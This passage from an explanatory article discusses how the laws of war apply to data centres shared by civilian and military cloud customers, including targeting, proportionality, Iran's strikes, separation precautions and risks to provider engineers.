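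Running AI on intelligence reports for a current operation would clearly meet the first part of the test, but storing personnel files for park rangers would not. Having trained a model in a building is also not enough if the military no longer uses that building.

A building that serves both hospitals and an army can become a military target as a whole. The attacker must still judge whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage, but governments disagree about what to count. Suppose 50 of a building's 1,000 servers run military intelligence software. According to Klonowska and Schmitt, the United States and Israel would not count damage to the other 950 if an attacker could not hit the military servers separately, but the International Committee of the Red Cross would. All three would count foreseeable deaths, such as those caused by shutting down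 a hospital's systems.

Moffet and Travers thought Iran's strikes were probably war crimes. The researcher Vincent Boulanin told Euronews (2026) that the site was very likely purely civilian, which would make the attack unlawful. Klonowska and Schmitt thought the public evidence was too limited to judge definitively, though they doubted that the US military kept its most sensitive work there. The Pentagon generally requires its cloud data to stay in the United States or on its own premises unless an official authorises otherwise.

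Governments must take feasible precautions to protect civilians from attacks, which may mean keeping military workloads out of buildings that serve the public. The Pentagon's dedicated regions and modular data centres partly do this. Providers also have their own reasons to insist on separation, since they are responsible for their staff and for customers who never agreed to share a building with an army. A provider can refuse to put military work in an ordinary region without judging whether the work is justified.

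However, separation may reduce the provider's influence if the military moves into its own air-gapped building. Provider staff who work at a separate military site also face more risk. UNIDIR warns that civilian engineers may have to work near the front line to maintain rented systems, and that they could lose their legal protection from attack if their work counts as taking a direct part in the fighting.
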